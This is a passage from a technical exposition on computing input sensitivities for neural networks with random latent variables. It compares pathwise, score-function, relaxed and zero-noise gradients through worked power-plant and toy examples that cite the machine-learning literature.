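Researchers first used the reparameterization trick in deep learning to train networks. Training needs the derivative of the average loss with respect to the weights, and the encoder's weights affect that loss through the distribution of z. Kingma and Welling used the trick to get this derivative in their original paper on the variational autoencoder. Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra developed the same idea at the same time for networks with several layers of latent variables, in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (2014).

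The reparameterisation trick works equally well for the derivatives an explanation needs, which are taken with respect to the input. Kingma and Welling note in their later introduction that a model's data can play the same role as its parameters, except that nobody optimises over the data.

Other fields had used such derivatives for explanation long before. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) traces the method to 1983 work by Ho and Cao, who called it infinitesimal perturbation analysis. In finance, an option's "delta" is the derivative of its expected payoff with respect to today's share price, an input rather than a trained parameter. Traders use delta to measure and offset their risk.

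Explaining a prediction tolerates less noise in the gradient than training does. Training takes many small steps, so errors in single draws tend to cancel out. In their original experiments, Kingma and Welling found that one draw per data point was enough if each step used about 100 data points. An explanation of one prediction has no later steps in which errors could cancel, so a single draw may give a misleading ranking. Mohamed and colleagues similarly call low variance essential wherever the gradient's actual value is itself of interest.

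### The pathwise derivative

For a network with one latent variable, y = f(z) with z = μ(x) + σ(x)ε. While ε stays fixed, a small change in xᵢ changes z at the rate ∂μ/∂xᵢ + ε ∂σ/∂xᵢ. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

∂y/∂xᵢ = f′(z) · (∂μ/∂xᵢ + ε ∂σ/∂xᵢ).

This is called the pathwise derivative because it follows the path of one draw of ε through the network. With several latent variables, the derivative is the sum of one term of this form for each variable. One backward pass per draw still gives the derivatives with respect to all the inputs.

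In this formula, the noise multiplies the slope of σ and also determines z, and therefore the decoder's slope f′(z). The pathwise derivative is the same for every draw if σ does not depend on the input and the decoder is linear. Otherwise it is usually a random variable. In the plant example, it is −12 × (0.15 + 0.05ε) = −1.8 − 0.6ε megawatts per degree, which has a mean of −1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6.

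A slightly different network shows what this randomness can do to a ranking. It has two inputs, and the encoder simply passes them on as the mean and the standard deviation:

μ = x₁, σ = x₂ (with x₂ positive), y = z².

So y = (x₁ + x₂ε)². At the point x = (1, 2), z is 1 + 2ε and the gradient is

2(1 + 2ε) · (1, ε).

A few draws give very different results:

| ε | z | y | ∂y/∂x₁ | ∂y/∂x₂ | Ranked first |
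|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −3 | 9 | −6 | 12 | x₂ |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | tie |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | x₁ |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 | tie |
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 20 | x₂ |

The two derivatives differ only by the factor ε, so x₁ ranks first by absolute value whenever ε is between −1 and 1 (except at exactly −0.5, where both derivatives are zero). A normal draw falls in that range about 68% of the time. x₂ ranks first in the other 32% of draws, even though the input and the network are the same.

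The sign of each derivative also depends on ε. Raising x₁ lowers the output when ε is below −0.5, which happens in about 31% of draws. Raising x₂ lowers it when ε is between −0.5 and 0, which happens in about 19% of draws. The input and output together do not determine the gradient, because ε = 1 and ε = −2 both give an output of 9 but have gradients of (6, 6) and (−6, 12).

### When averaging and differentiating can change places

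An analyst can get a single answer by averaging over ε, either by averaging the output and then differentiating it, or by differentiating for each draw and then averaging the derivatives. In the example, the mean output is x₁² + x₂², because a squared normal variable has a mean of μ² + σ². The gradient of the mean output is (2x₁, 2x₂), which is (2, 4) at the point (1, 2). The pathwise derivatives at this point are 2 + 4ε and 2ε + 4ε², which also average 2 and 4 because ε averages 0 and ε² averages 1.

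x₂ ranks first by this average, although x₁ ranks first in most single draws. The derivative with respect to x₂ is often small, but it becomes very large when ε is large, which raises its average.

Differentiating and averaging can be done in either order because the distribution of ε does not depend on x. The mean output is then a weighted average with fixed weights, so its derivative is the weighted average of the derivatives. Without the reparameterization trick, the weights are the probabilities of the values of z, and these probabilities change with x. In this example, averaging the derivatives with z held fixed would give zero for both inputs, because y depends on x only through z.

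Because ε has infinitely many possible values, the exchange also requires some regularity. It is enough that, for almost every ε, the output is continuous in the input near the point and differentiable there, and that nearby slopes stay below a bound whose average over ε is finite. ReLU networks normally meet these conditions. Their outputs have kinks but no jumps, and a random z almost never lands exactly on a kink.

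Exchanging the derivative and the average can fail if the output jumps, so Mohamed and colleagues rule out the pathwise method for discontinuous functions. Suppose the plant's operators want to know how temperature affects the chance of producing less than 450 megawatts. The output is 1 if the prediction is below 450 and 0 otherwise. For almost every draw, a tiny change in temperature leaves the prediction on the same side of 450, so the pathwise derivative is 0, and so is its average. But the chance of falling below 450 is about 4.8% at 20 °C and about 6.0% a tenth of a degree higher, so the true derivative is about 12 percentage points per degree, not 0.

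A saliency map for a classifier has the same problem if the analyst differentiates the predicted label, which jumps from one class to another, instead of the class probability. One remedy is to smooth the function over the jump. Mohamed and colleagues note that this can be done for some functions without making the gradient wrong.

### Different gradients from the same distribution

A pathwise derivative measures how the output of a single draw would change if the input changed slightly and the noise stayed the same. The derivative depends on what "the same noise" means, because noise can be turned into z in more than one way.

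In the example, the single noise variable can be replaced with a mixture of two independent ones:

z = x₁ + x₂(ε₁ cos θ + ε₂ sin θ).

The mixture is a rotation, so it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for any angle θ, and z has the same distribution as before. This is still true if the angle depends on the input. Let θ = x₁ − 1, which is zero at the point (1, 2), so z there is 1 + 2ε₁, as in the original version. When x₁ rises from 1, the angle changes and ε₂ begins to affect z, so the derivative of z with respect to x₁ at that point is 1 + 2ε₂ instead of 1.

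When ε₁ = 1, the output is still 9, but the gradient changes from (6, 6) to (18, 6) if ε₂ = 1 and to (−6, 6) if ε₂ = −1. The gradient averaged over both noise variables is still (2, 4).

How often each input ranks first also changes. With θ = 10(x₁ − 1), x₁ ranks first in about 97% of draws instead of 68%. With θ = 10(x₂ − 2), x₂ ranks first in about 96%. All these networks give the same distribution of outputs at every input. The usual training loss depends only on the distribution of z, so no amount of data could show which network is right.

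Jankowiak and Karaletsos (2018), in *Pathwise Derivatives for Multivariate Distributions*, describe the general case. The derivative of z with respect to a parameter is unique when z is deterministic, but generally has infinitely many valid versions when z is random. For normally distributed latent variables, one large family of versions differs by small rotations of the noise, like the one above. The term that a rotation adds to the derivative always averages to zero. Jankowiak and Karaletsos adjust the rotation so that the gradients vary less from draw to draw, which speeds up training. Having a choice of versions is a problem when the gradients are used to explain the network, because their spread partly reflects which version was chosen.

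A rotating noise source would be unrealistic in a power plant model, but ordinary models involve similar choices. If the encoder lets the latent variables correlate, the usual formula is z = μ + Lε, where LLᵀ is the covariance of z. Many matrices L meet this condition. Kingma and Welling allow either a lower or an upper triangular one, and the two can give different gradients for the same z.

Jankowiak and Obermeyer (2018), in *Pathwise Derivatives Beyond the Reparameterization Trick*, picture the possible values of z as a cloud of particles. When a parameter changes, every valid formula changes the cloud's shape in the same way but moves the individual particles differently. The paper proposes the one formula that moves the particles least overall. The standard formula for uncorrelated latent variables, z = μ + σε, already meets this condition because each noise variable moves only its own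 latent variable. This is a reason to use it by default, but it doesn't prove that its gradients describe the real system, because which formula moves the particles least depends on the units of the latent variables.

Where the noise enters also matters. Lam, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Rao-Blackwellised Reparameterisation Gradients*, study networks in which a layer adds up several noisy quantities. They average the gradient over all the noise values that would give the layer the same sums, which leaves the mean gradient unchanged and never increases the variance. Similarly, in the rotation example, averaging over ε₂ with ε₁ fixed at 1 recovers the original gradient of (6, 6).

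Rezende and colleagues give an alternative to the pathwise derivative. For a smooth decoder f, the derivative of the mean output with respect to σ is the average of σf″(z), where f″ is the second derivative. In the example, σf″(z) and the pathwise derivative with respect to x₂ both average 4 over all draws, but σf″(z) is 2 × 2 = 4 for every draw, whereas the pathwise derivative is 6 for one draw and 12 for another.

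A claim such as "x₁ ranks first in 68% of draws" is therefore incomplete without the formula used to compute z. The gradient of the mean output does not need that formula, because it depends only on how the distribution of outputs changes with the input.

### Latent variables that do not depend on the input

Some models draw z from a fixed distribution, independently of x, and pass it to the network as an extra input, so y = f(x, z). The derivative is then ∂f/∂xᵢ at the drawn z, and the analyst does not need the reparameterization trick.

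Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments*, use a network of this kind in reinforcement learning. The network takes the current state, an action and a random vector, and returns a possible total of future rewards. Backpropagation gives the derivative of that total with respect to the action. Debes and Tuytelaars treat this derivative as a random variable and train the network to match its whole distribution. They argue that methods that learn a single gradient may struggle in noisy environments. They compute the training targets by differentiating through a variational autoencoder that models the environment, so the learned distribution of gradients depends on both the environment and how the autoencoder turns noise into outcomes.

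The reparameterization trick makes the two kinds of model look alike. The function (x₁ + x₂ε)² could equally describe a network that receives ε as an extra input. The two descriptions differ in which variable is called z. In the original description, z is calculated from x, so holding z fixed removes the effect of x. In the other, z is the random input ε, and holding it fixed is correct because it does not depend on x.

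Many prediction models combine the two, because the decoder receives x directly as well as a z that depends on x. The pathwise derivative then has a direct part and a part that goes through z:

∂y/∂xᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ + ∂f/∂z · (∂μ/∂xᵢ + ε ∂σ/∂xᵢ).

A programmer can easily leave out the second part, the effect through z, by accident. In the deep-learning library PyTorch, `rsample` draws z with the reparameterization trick and `sample` draws it without. If the program uses `sample`, the backward pass stops at z and returns only the direct part. No error message appears, and the resulting numbers look plausible. Suppose that in a plant model the direct effect of warming is −0.5 megawatts per degree and the effect through z averages −1.3. The program would report −0.5 instead of an average of −1.8, and temperature might fall several places in the ranking.

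### Distributions without a simple formula

The normal distribution is easy to reparameterise because shifting and stretching a standard normal variable gives any other normal variable. Some continuous distributions have no such formula, including the gamma distribution, which modellers use for quantities that must be positive. Software usually draws from the gamma distribution by proposing values and rejecting some of them, and the decision to reject is a jump with no useful derivative.

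Figurnov, Mohamed and Mnih (2018), in *Implicit Reparameterization Gradients*, avoid differentiating the sampling procedure. Their method uses F, the probability that a draw is at most z, and q, the density at z. If a draw is at the 84th percentile, it should stay at the 84th percentile when the input changes slightly. This requires it to move at the rate

∂z/∂xᵢ = −(∂F/∂xᵢ) / q(z).

The computer can draw z by any method and apply this formula afterwards. For a normal distribution, the formula gives ∂μ/∂xᵢ + ε ∂σ/∂xᵢ, the same as the ordinary reparameterization trick. Figurnov and colleagues used the method to train variational autoencoders with several kinds of latent variable, including angles. The method works only for continuous distributions.

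### Discrete latent variables

A discrete latent variable takes one of a list of values. Suppose z is 1 if the plant's air filter is blocked and 0 if it is clear, and the decoder predicts 440 megawatts for a blocked filter and 460 for a clear one. At the current humidity, the encoder returns a probability p = 0.3 of a blocked filter, and each extra percentage point of humidity raises p by 0.02. The mean output is 460 − 20p = 454 megawatts, and its derivative with respect to humidity is −20 × 0.02 = −0.4 megawatts per point.

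The computer can still separate the noise from the input by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and setting z to 1 if the number is below p. But z is then a step function of p, so for almost every draw, a tiny change in humidity doesn't change z, and the pathwise derivative is 0. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, explain that the same happens with any number of categories. The computer can choose a category by adding random noise to each category's score and picking the highest, but the derivative of this choice is zero everywhere except at the points where the choice changes, and there it is undefined.

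If the latent variables have few possible values, it is best to avoid sampling. The mean output is the sum of each value's output times its probability, and ordinary backpropagation can differentiate that sum. Maddison and colleagues say this is always preferable when feasible. But the sum needs a term for every combination of values, and 20 latent variables with two values each have more than a million combinations.

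#### Score-function estimators

The score-function estimator uses the fact that the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. If the decoder receives x only through z, this gives

∂(mean output)/∂xᵢ = average of f(z) · ∂ln p(z|x)/∂xᵢ.

Here p(z|x) is the probability of the drawn value. In the filter example, the derivative of the logarithm is 0.02/0.3 = 0.067 for a blocked filter and −0.02/0.7 = −0.029 for a clear one. Multiplying by the outputs gives about 29.3 and −13.1, respectively. The average, 0.3 × 29.3 − 0.7 × 13.1, is −0.4, as it should be.

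Neither single value is close to −0.4, and one has the wrong sign. Subtracting a constant from the output before multiplying leaves the average unchanged and can greatly reduce the spread. If the constant is the mean output, 454, the two values become −0.93 and −0.17, and the standard deviation falls from about 19.5 to 0.35. Researchers call this constant a baseline, but it is unrelated to the baseline in integrated gradients.

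*A unified view of likelihood ratio and reparameterization gradients* (Parmas and Sugiyama, 2021) describes the score-function and pathwise methods as two ways to track how probability moves. The pathwise method moves each draw and keeps its weight fixed, while the score-function method changes the weight and keeps the draw in place. The score-function method therefore doesn't need the decoder's derivative, and it also works for continuous latent variables and for outputs that jump, such as whether the plant produces less than 450 megawatts.

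The score-function estimator is usually noisier than the pathwise one. Kingma and Welling rejected its basic form for their autoencoder because the variance was too high. However, Mohamed and colleagues show that the pathwise estimator can be noisier when the function varies very rapidly. For explanations, a pathwise derivative describes how one output would change, given a stated formula for z. A single score-function value has no such meaning, because only the average of these values is a sensitivity.

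#### Continuous relaxations

Maddison and colleagues replace the discrete variable with a continuous one that usually lies close to one of the allowed values. In the filter example, z could be 0.02 or 0.97 instead of 0 or 1. They divide the noisy scores by a number called the temperature, then pass them through a softmax instead of picking the highest. At low temperatures z is almost always close to 0 or 1, but intermediate values become common as the temperature rises. The softmax makes the whole calculation differentiable, so the pathwise method works again.

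The result is the derivative of the relaxed network, which differs from the original. At a temperature of 1, the relaxed z in the filter example has a mean of 0.36 instead of 0.3, and the derivative of the mean output is about −0.30 megawatts per point instead of −0.40. Lowering the temperature reduces this error but makes the gradients noisier, because most draws then have a slope close to zero and a few have a very large one.

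Maddison and colleagues found that relaxed training was competitive with a leading score-function method, sometimes better and sometimes worse. They evaluated the trained networks with the discrete variables restored. An analyst who explains such a network with relaxed gradients is ranking inputs for the relaxed model rather than the one used to make predictions. The decoder's response to a half-blocked filter affects the ranking, even if the finished network only receives a 0 or a 1.

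## Setting the noise to zero at a nominal operating point

An analyst who wants a single ranking from a random derivative can fix the noise at one value and differentiate there. The natural choice is ε = 0, the centre of the noise distribution. The latent variable then equals the encoder's mean, z = μ(x), and the network becomes a deterministic function of its inputs. The reference input and zero noise together form the nominal operating point, and the derivative there is called the zero-noise gradient.

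### The procedure

1. Choose a reference input. For the power plant, this could be an average hour or the plant's design conditions.
2. Set ε to 0 for every latent variable, so that z = μ(x). In PyTorch, this means giving the decoder the `mean` of the encoder's distribution instead of a draw from `rsample`.
3. Run the network forwards, then backpropagate from the chosen output to the inputs.
4. Multiply the absolute value of each derivative by the input's typical variation, such as its standard deviation.
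5. Rank the inputs by these scaled scores.

Suppose that in the plant model each degree of warming raises μ by 0.15, each extra millibar of pressure lowers it by 0.005, and the decoder computes 460 − 12z as before. The zero-noise derivatives are −1.8 megawatts per degree and +0.06 megawatts per millibar. If the standard deviations are 7 °C and 6 millibars, the scaled scores are 12.6 and 0.36 megawatts, so temperature ranks first.

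Step 4 has another version for measurement errors, in which metrologists multiply the derivative, which they call a sensitivity coefficient, by the input's standard uncertainty. This uncertainty describes how far the reading may be off. The University of Reading's *Introduction to sensitivity coefficients* explains that the product has the unit of the final result. With a thermometer uncertain by 0.1 °C and a barometer uncertain by 5 millibars, temperature would score 0.18 megawatts and pressure 0.30 megawatts, so pressure would rank first.

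Setting ε to 0 simplifies the pathwise derivative. In general it is f′(z) · (∂μ/∂xᵢ + ε ∂σ/∂xᵢ), but at zero noise only

f′(μ) · ∂μ/∂xᵢ

remains, plus the direct part if the decoder also receives x. The slope of σ has disappeared. An input that affects only the amount of noise therefore gets a score of exactly zero, however strongly the output responds to noise. In the earlier example y = (x₁ + x₂ε)², where x₁ is the mean of z and x₂ its standard deviation, the zero-noise gradient at (1, 2) is (2, 0).

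### The engineering precedent

Control engineers routinely replace a nonlinear system with a linear approximation around an operating point, such as full load for a power plant. The approximation uses the Jacobian at that point, so it is accurate only nearby. This is often good enough, because a controller keeps the system close to the operating point.

The extended Kalman filter also sets noise to zero. It estimates the state of a changing system, such as the position of an aircraft, from imperfect measurements. In *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, Welch and Bishop (1995) write the next state as a nonlinear function of the current state, a control input and a noise term. The noise at each step is unknown, so the filter predicts the next state and computes its Jacobians with the noise set to zero.

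But the filter also computes the derivative of the next state with respect to the noise, and combines this with the noise's variance to work out how uncertain the prediction is. The corresponding derivative in the plant model is −12 × 0.2 = −2.4 megawatts per unit of ε, which gives the correct standard deviation of 2.4 megawatts. A zero-noise ranking omits this uncertainty calculation. The filter also recomputes all its Jacobians at every time step because the operating point moves, whereas an analyst may report one ranking for one reference input.

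Even so, Welch and Bishop call the extended filter "ad hoc". A fundamental flaw, they write, is that normally distributed variables are no longer normal after a nonlinear transformation. A similar concern arises in measurement science. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), a draft amendment to the international guide on measurement uncertainty from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), requires higher-order terms in the estimate of the output when the nonlinearity is significant.

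The analogy with a power plant is also imperfect because nothing holds ε near zero the way a controller can hold a pressure near a set value. The standard deviation of ε is 1, so z typically departs from μ by about σ. The linear approximation is good only if the decoder is nearly linear over that distance.

### Models that use the latent mean

Zero noise is the right choice if the finished model itself uses z = μ(x). Training a variational autoencoder requires random draws, but Bonheme and Grzes (2021) note in *Be More Active!* that people generally use the means instead for later tasks, such as training a classifier on the latent variables. The finished model then has no noise, so the zero-noise gradient is its full gradient.

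Some such classifiers receive something other than the mean alone. *Improving VAE-based Representation Learning* (2022) compared several classifier inputs, including random draws of z and the mean joined to the standard deviation. A classifier that receives both the mean and the standard deviation is also deterministic, but its gradient includes the effect of each input on σ, which setting ε to zero in the original network would not reproduce.

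Some published explanations also use the mean. In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) trained variational autoencoders on handwritten digits and simple shapes, then scored each pixel's importance to each latent variable. The latent variables were random during training, but they computed the scores for μ alone. This is enough to explain the average value of z, because that average is μ. The scores do not show which pixels make the encoder more or less certain, because that information is in σ.

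*Attri-VAE* (2022), which deals with medical images, instead draws z at random. It then makes a heatmap by backpropagating from each latent variable of interest to a late layer of the encoder, following a method from *Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders* (2019). The gradient of a drawn z contains the slope of σ multiplied by ε, so two runs on the same scan can give different heatmaps. Using μ would remove this variation.

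No published study seems to present the whole zero-noise procedure as a convention and compare its rankings with rankings that include the noise. The nearest thing to a test is in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016), which trained image classifiers with a random latent layer and attacked them with adversarial examples, images altered slightly to cause a mistake. The experiments normally averaged the predicted probabilities over 12 draws of z, partly to give the attacks a consistent gradient. Running the classifiers in a "mean mode", with every σ forced to zero, had "no noticeable impact on the results".

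This is encouraging because the attacks use the derivatives of the output with respect to the pixels. But Alemi and colleagues measured how well the attacks worked, not how the derivatives ranked the pixels, and two networks can be equally easy to fool through different pixels.

Their other results show how much depends on the amount of noise. Training included a penalty, with weight β, that limits how much information about the image z can carry. A larger β makes the noise larger relative to the distance between classes. For networks with only two latent variables, the error rates on handwritten digits were:

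| Penalty weight β | Error with one draw of z | Error averaging over 12 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.24% | 3.18% |
| 0.1 | 4.32% | 3.44% |
| 1 | 62.81% | 33.82% |

At the smallest β, the draw hardly affects the prediction, so replacing it with the mean is unlikely to do much harm. At the largest β, predictions from single draws are much worse than the averaged prediction, so an explanation computed at any single noise value may be unreliable. The table is only a rough guide because it compares predictions rather than gradients and does not include a zero-noise run.

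### Repeatability and cost

The zero-noise gradient is the same on every run and takes one backward pass, while an average over 100 draws takes 100. These advantages matter for a large image model, but less for a model with four weather readings, where 100 passes take almost no time. An analyst can also make an average repeatable by fixing the random seed, although a different seed would give a slightly different answer.

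A single-draw gradient is partly arbitrary when it depends on which formula turns the noise into z, as in the earlier example with rotated noise. Setting the noise to zero avoids this problem in some cases. Rotating a vector of zeros still gives zeros, so the zero-noise gradient in that example is (2, 0) for every rotation. For correlated latent variables, the zero-noise gradient is also the same whether the modeller uses a lower or an upper triangular matrix.

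A sensitivity analysis with the noise set to zero can be inaccurate if the finished model samples z or averages its predictions over many draws, because the analysis omits the noise's effects on that model's behaviour.

### The terms that zero noise leaves out

A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there, shows what is missing. For a small σ,

f(μ + σε) ≈ f(μ) + σε f′(μ) + ½σ²ε² f″(μ).

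The average of ε is 0 and the average of ε² is 1, so averaging over the noise gives

E[f(z)] ≈ f(μ) + ½σ² f″(μ),

where E means the average. The term ½σ²f″(μ) is the kind of higher-order term that the JCGM amendment requires. Both μ and σ can depend on the input, so the gradient of the mean output is approximately

f′(μ) ∂μ/∂xᵢ + σ f″(μ) ∂σ/∂xᵢ + ½σ² f‴(μ) ∂μ/∂xᵢ.

The zero-noise gradient keeps only f′(μ) ∂μ/∂xᵢ.

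The term σ f″(μ) ∂σ/∂xᵢ describes how the input changes the mean output by changing the amount of noise. If the decoder curves upwards, draws on one side of μ raise the output by more than draws on the other side lower it, so more noise raises the mean. The term ½σ² f‴(μ) ∂μ/∂xᵢ arises because the decoder's curvature can change as the input moves μ.

In the example y = (x₁ + x₂ε)², the decoder is z², with f″ = 2 and f‴ = 0. At (1, 2), the only missing term is σ f″(μ) ∂σ/∂x₂ = 2 × 2 × 1 = 4:

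| Quantity at (1, 2) | Output | ∂/∂x₁ | ∂/∂x₂ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero noise | 1 | 2 | 0 | x₁ |
| Mean over the noise | 5 | 2 | 4 | x₂ |

Setting the noise to zero reverses the ranking of the inputs. It makes x₂ look irrelevant, although x₂ has twice the effect of x₁ on the mean output. An analyst who used this ranking to decide which input to drop would drop x₂ instead of x₁.

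The gradient of the mean output is (2x₁, 2x₂), so for positive inputs, setting the noise to zero reverses the ranking only where the standard deviation x₂ is larger than the mean x₁. At (1, 0.1), the gradient of the mean is (2, 0.2), and both methods rank x₁ first. The zero-noise score for x₂ is still wrong, but the error does not change the ranking.

With several independent latent variables, the omitted part is a sum with two terms for each variable, so it can be large even if every σ is small. If 100 latent variables each shift a derivative by 0.02 in the same direction, the total shift is 2, as large as the zero-noise derivative of x₁ in the example.

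#### Two points instead of one

The analyst can often recover the missing terms without random sampling. For one latent variable, averaging the gradients at ε = −1 and ε = 1 is enough. In the example, these gradients are (−2, 2) and (6, 6), and their average, (2, 4), is exactly the gradient of the mean output.

Averaging the gradients at noise values of −1 and 1 works because these two values have the same mean, variance and average cube as the noise, so the method is exact for any decoder that is a polynomial of degree three or less. It gives the same result every time, as setting the noise to zero does, and needs two backward passes. The later unscented Kalman filter similarly replaces the extended Kalman filter's linearisation at one point with a small set of fixed points. The number of points grows with the number of latent variables, and the method can still fail for decoders with sharp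 bends.

### When nothing is lost

The zero-noise gradient is exact if everything after z is linear, because the average of a linear function is the function's value at the average input. In the plant model, the decoder 460 − 12z gives −1.8 megawatts per degree both at zero noise and on average, even though the pathwise derivative varies between draws when temperature affects σ.

The decoder may also use x directly, as long as its output is linear in z for each fixed x. If y = a(x) + b(x)z, the mean output is a(x) + b(x)μ(x), which is also the zero-noise output. The gradients also agree exactly if σ is the same for every input and the decoder is quadratic, because the mean output then differs from the zero-noise output only by a constant.

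"Everything after z" includes any operation the analyst applies to the output before differentiating. In their digit classifiers, Alemi and colleagues computed the class scores as a linear function of z and then passed them through a softmax. Setting the noise to zero therefore gives the exact gradient of the mean class scores, but generally not of the mean probabilities.

The gap can be large for a confident classifier. If the difference z between two classes' scores has μ = 4 and σ = 2, then at zero noise the favoured class has a probability of 0.98, with derivatives of 0.018 with respect to μ and 0 with respect to σ. The mean probability is 0.93, and its derivatives are about 0.047 and −0.053. Setting the noise to zero therefore understates the effect of μ by more than half and gives σ no effect, although σ affects the mean probability more than μ does. Some draws land where the two classes'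 scores are close, and there the probability changes much faster than at z = μ.

The same caution applies to reconstruction errors. *Zero-Variance Gradients for Variational Autoencoders* (Shao, Liu and Van den Broeck, 2025) calculates the mean squared error of a linear decoder without sampling. This error equals the squared error at the latent mean plus a term for the variance of each latent variable. The variance terms appear because squaring is nonlinear, even though the decoder is linear.

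For example, suppose the model's mean prediction for an hour is 454 megawatts, and the plant recorded exactly that. At zero noise, the squared error is 0, and so is its derivative with respect to every input. Averaged over the noise, the squared error is 12² × 0.2² = 5.76. If σ rises by 0.05 per degree of warming, this average rises at a rate of 2 × 144 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 2.88 per degree. An analyst who set the noise to zero would miss that warming makes the model's predictions less accurate.

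Shao and colleagues show that sampling can be removed while keeping the noise. Their formula uses the latent mean and variance directly, so its gradient is the same on every run. In training on handwritten digits, it reached a given quality of fit in 45 passes through the data, compared with 90 for ordinary sampling. For deep nonlinear decoders, which generally have no such formula, they use the exact gradient of a linear decoder only to guide early training.

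#### Active and passive latent variables

Trained autoencoders often come close to the exact case even when their decoders are nonlinear. Bonheme and Grzes describe a common pattern, the polarised regime, in which the latent variables for a given input fall into two groups. Active variables carry information and have a variance far below 1, so z is close to μ. Passive variables have a mean near 0 and a variance near 1, so they are almost pure noise, and the decoder ignores them.

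The omitted terms should be small for both active and passive variables. They contain σ or σ², which is small for active variables, and derivatives of the decoder with respect to z, which are close to zero for passive ones. This may also help explain why Alemi and colleagues saw so little difference in mean mode. Setting the noise to zero can still introduce significant error, because even a small σ can matter if the decoder curves sharply.

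Some variables, which Bonheme and Grzes call mixed variables, are active for some inputs and passive for others. σ has to change from near 0 to near 1 somewhere between the two kinds of input, so its slope may be large there. Ignoring ∂σ/∂xᵢ is therefore risky at a reference input in that region.

Passive variables cause a different problem for a classifier that uses the latent means. Sampling noise hides the small variations in their means, and setting the noise to zero exposes them. Bonheme and Grzes found that these means are strongly correlated with other variables. If a classifier relies on them, inputs that had almost no effect on the original decoder could receive high sensitivity scores. The zero-noise gradient is still correct for that classifier, but it does not explain the autoencoder. Bonheme and Grzes suggest removing the passive variables when the later model is sensitive to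 correlated inputs.

### A decoder with a kink

For a ReLU decoder, the Taylor formula can wrongly imply that setting the noise to zero loses nothing. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so its second and third derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kink.

Let f(z) = max(0, z), with μ = −1 and σ = 1. At zero noise, z is −1, so the output and both derivatives are 0. But z is positive whenever ε is above 1, which happens in about 16% of draws. The decoder's slope is 1 in those draws, so the derivative of the mean output with respect to μ is 0.16. The derivative with respect to σ is ε in those draws and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.24 over all draws.

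Suppose one input sets μ and another sets σ. Gradients computed at zero noise indicate that neither input matters, although the mean output depends on both, and more strongly on the one that sets σ. This is a form of saturation, but the flat region is in the latent variable z, and the noise regularly moves z out of it.

The distance from the kink determines the size of the error:

| μ, with σ = 1 | Zero-noise derivatives (μ, σ) | Derivatives of the mean output (μ, σ) |
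|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0, 0 | 0.001, 0.004 |
| −1 | 0, 0 | 0.16, 0.24 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0.84, 0.24 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0.999, 0.004 |

Setting the noise to zero gives nearly the right gradient when μ is three standard deviations from the kink. But a real decoder may contain thousands of ReLUs, and for most inputs some of them are likely to be close to switching. Their errors may partly cancel or add up, and which has happened cannot be determined from the zero-noise gradient alone. Comparing it with the average gradient over a few dozen noise draws is a more direct check than estimating the decoder's curvature.

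### Is zero noise nominal?

Calling zero noise "nominal" suggests that it represents the model's normal behaviour. That is reasonable for z itself, since μ is the mean, median and most likely value of its normal distribution. After z passes through a nonlinear function, however, the mean, median and most likely value of the result generally differ.

A modeller who needs a positive latent variable might use z = exp(μ + σε). With μ = 0 and σ = 1, zero noise gives z = 1, which is the median. The mean is exp(½) = 1.65 and the most likely value is exp(−1) = 0.37. With σ = 2, the median is still 1, but the mean is 7.39. The derivatives of the mean with respect to μ and σ are then 7.39 and 14.78, while the zero-noise derivatives are 1 and 0. Adding the second-order Taylor term raises the derivative with respect to μ only from 1 to 3, because the Taylor formula is meant for small σ.

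If a model has one latent variable z and its output always rises or always falls as z rises, the zero-noise output is the median output, and the zero-noise gradient is the gradient of that median. An operator may reasonably prefer the median to the mean if rare extreme draws dominate the mean. But the zero-noise output is not generally the median for y = (x₁ + x₂ε)², which falls and then rises as z increases. At (1, 2), the zero-noise output is 1, while the median is about 2.3 and the mean is 5.

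#### Noise in many dimensions

With many latent variables, zero noise is also far from a typical draw. The squared length of a noise vector is the sum of its squared components, each of which averages 1, so in 100 dimensions the length is about 10. It rarely falls below 8 or rises above 12, and the chance that it is below 5 is less than one in a trillion. Although zero is the point with the highest probability density, training almost never samples noise near it.

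Setting the noise to zero matters if the decoder responds to the overall amount of noise. For example, if 100 latent variables each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the output is the sum of their squares, the output is 0 at zero noise but typically around 100 when the noise is sampled. The gradient at zero noise is therefore evaluated at a point that sampling almost never produces.

The objection is weaker for many real decoders. Zero is an ordinary value for each component, so a decoder that uses only a few components at a time may behave normally there. Draws for other training inputs may have landed near this input's μ, so the decoder could have learned sensible outputs in that region. If most of the 100 variables are passive, they account for most of the noise vector's length without affecting the output. The number of active variables and the size of their σ are therefore more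 informative than the total number of latent variables.

#### A derivative that vanishes only at zero

Sometimes zero is exceptional even with one latent variable. Suppose z comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, regardless of the input, and

y = x · tanh(10z).

The function tanh(10z) is close to −1 for most negative z and close to 1 for most positive z, and it rises steeply through 0 in between. It behaves almost like a hidden switch that determines whether x raises or lowers the output.

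The derivative with respect to x is tanh(10z), which is exactly 0 at z = 0, so a zero-noise analysis would rank x last or drop it. Few draws fall near z = 0, the midpoint of the derivative's steep change from −1 to 1. Over the draws, the absolute value of the derivative averages about 0.94, and it exceeds 0.5 in about 96% of them.

Averaging the output does not help here, because the positive and negative derivatives cancel and the gradient of the mean output is also 0. The influence of x shows only in the spread of the outputs.

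## Sensitivity of the average output and of its spread

An analyst who keeps the noise in the network has to decide what to average over it. For y = x · tanh(10z), where z is the noise, the gradient of the mean output with respect to x is 0, but the absolute value of the derivative averages about 0.94. Both numbers are correct, but the first measures how x affects the average output, while the second measures how strongly x affects individual outputs, on average.

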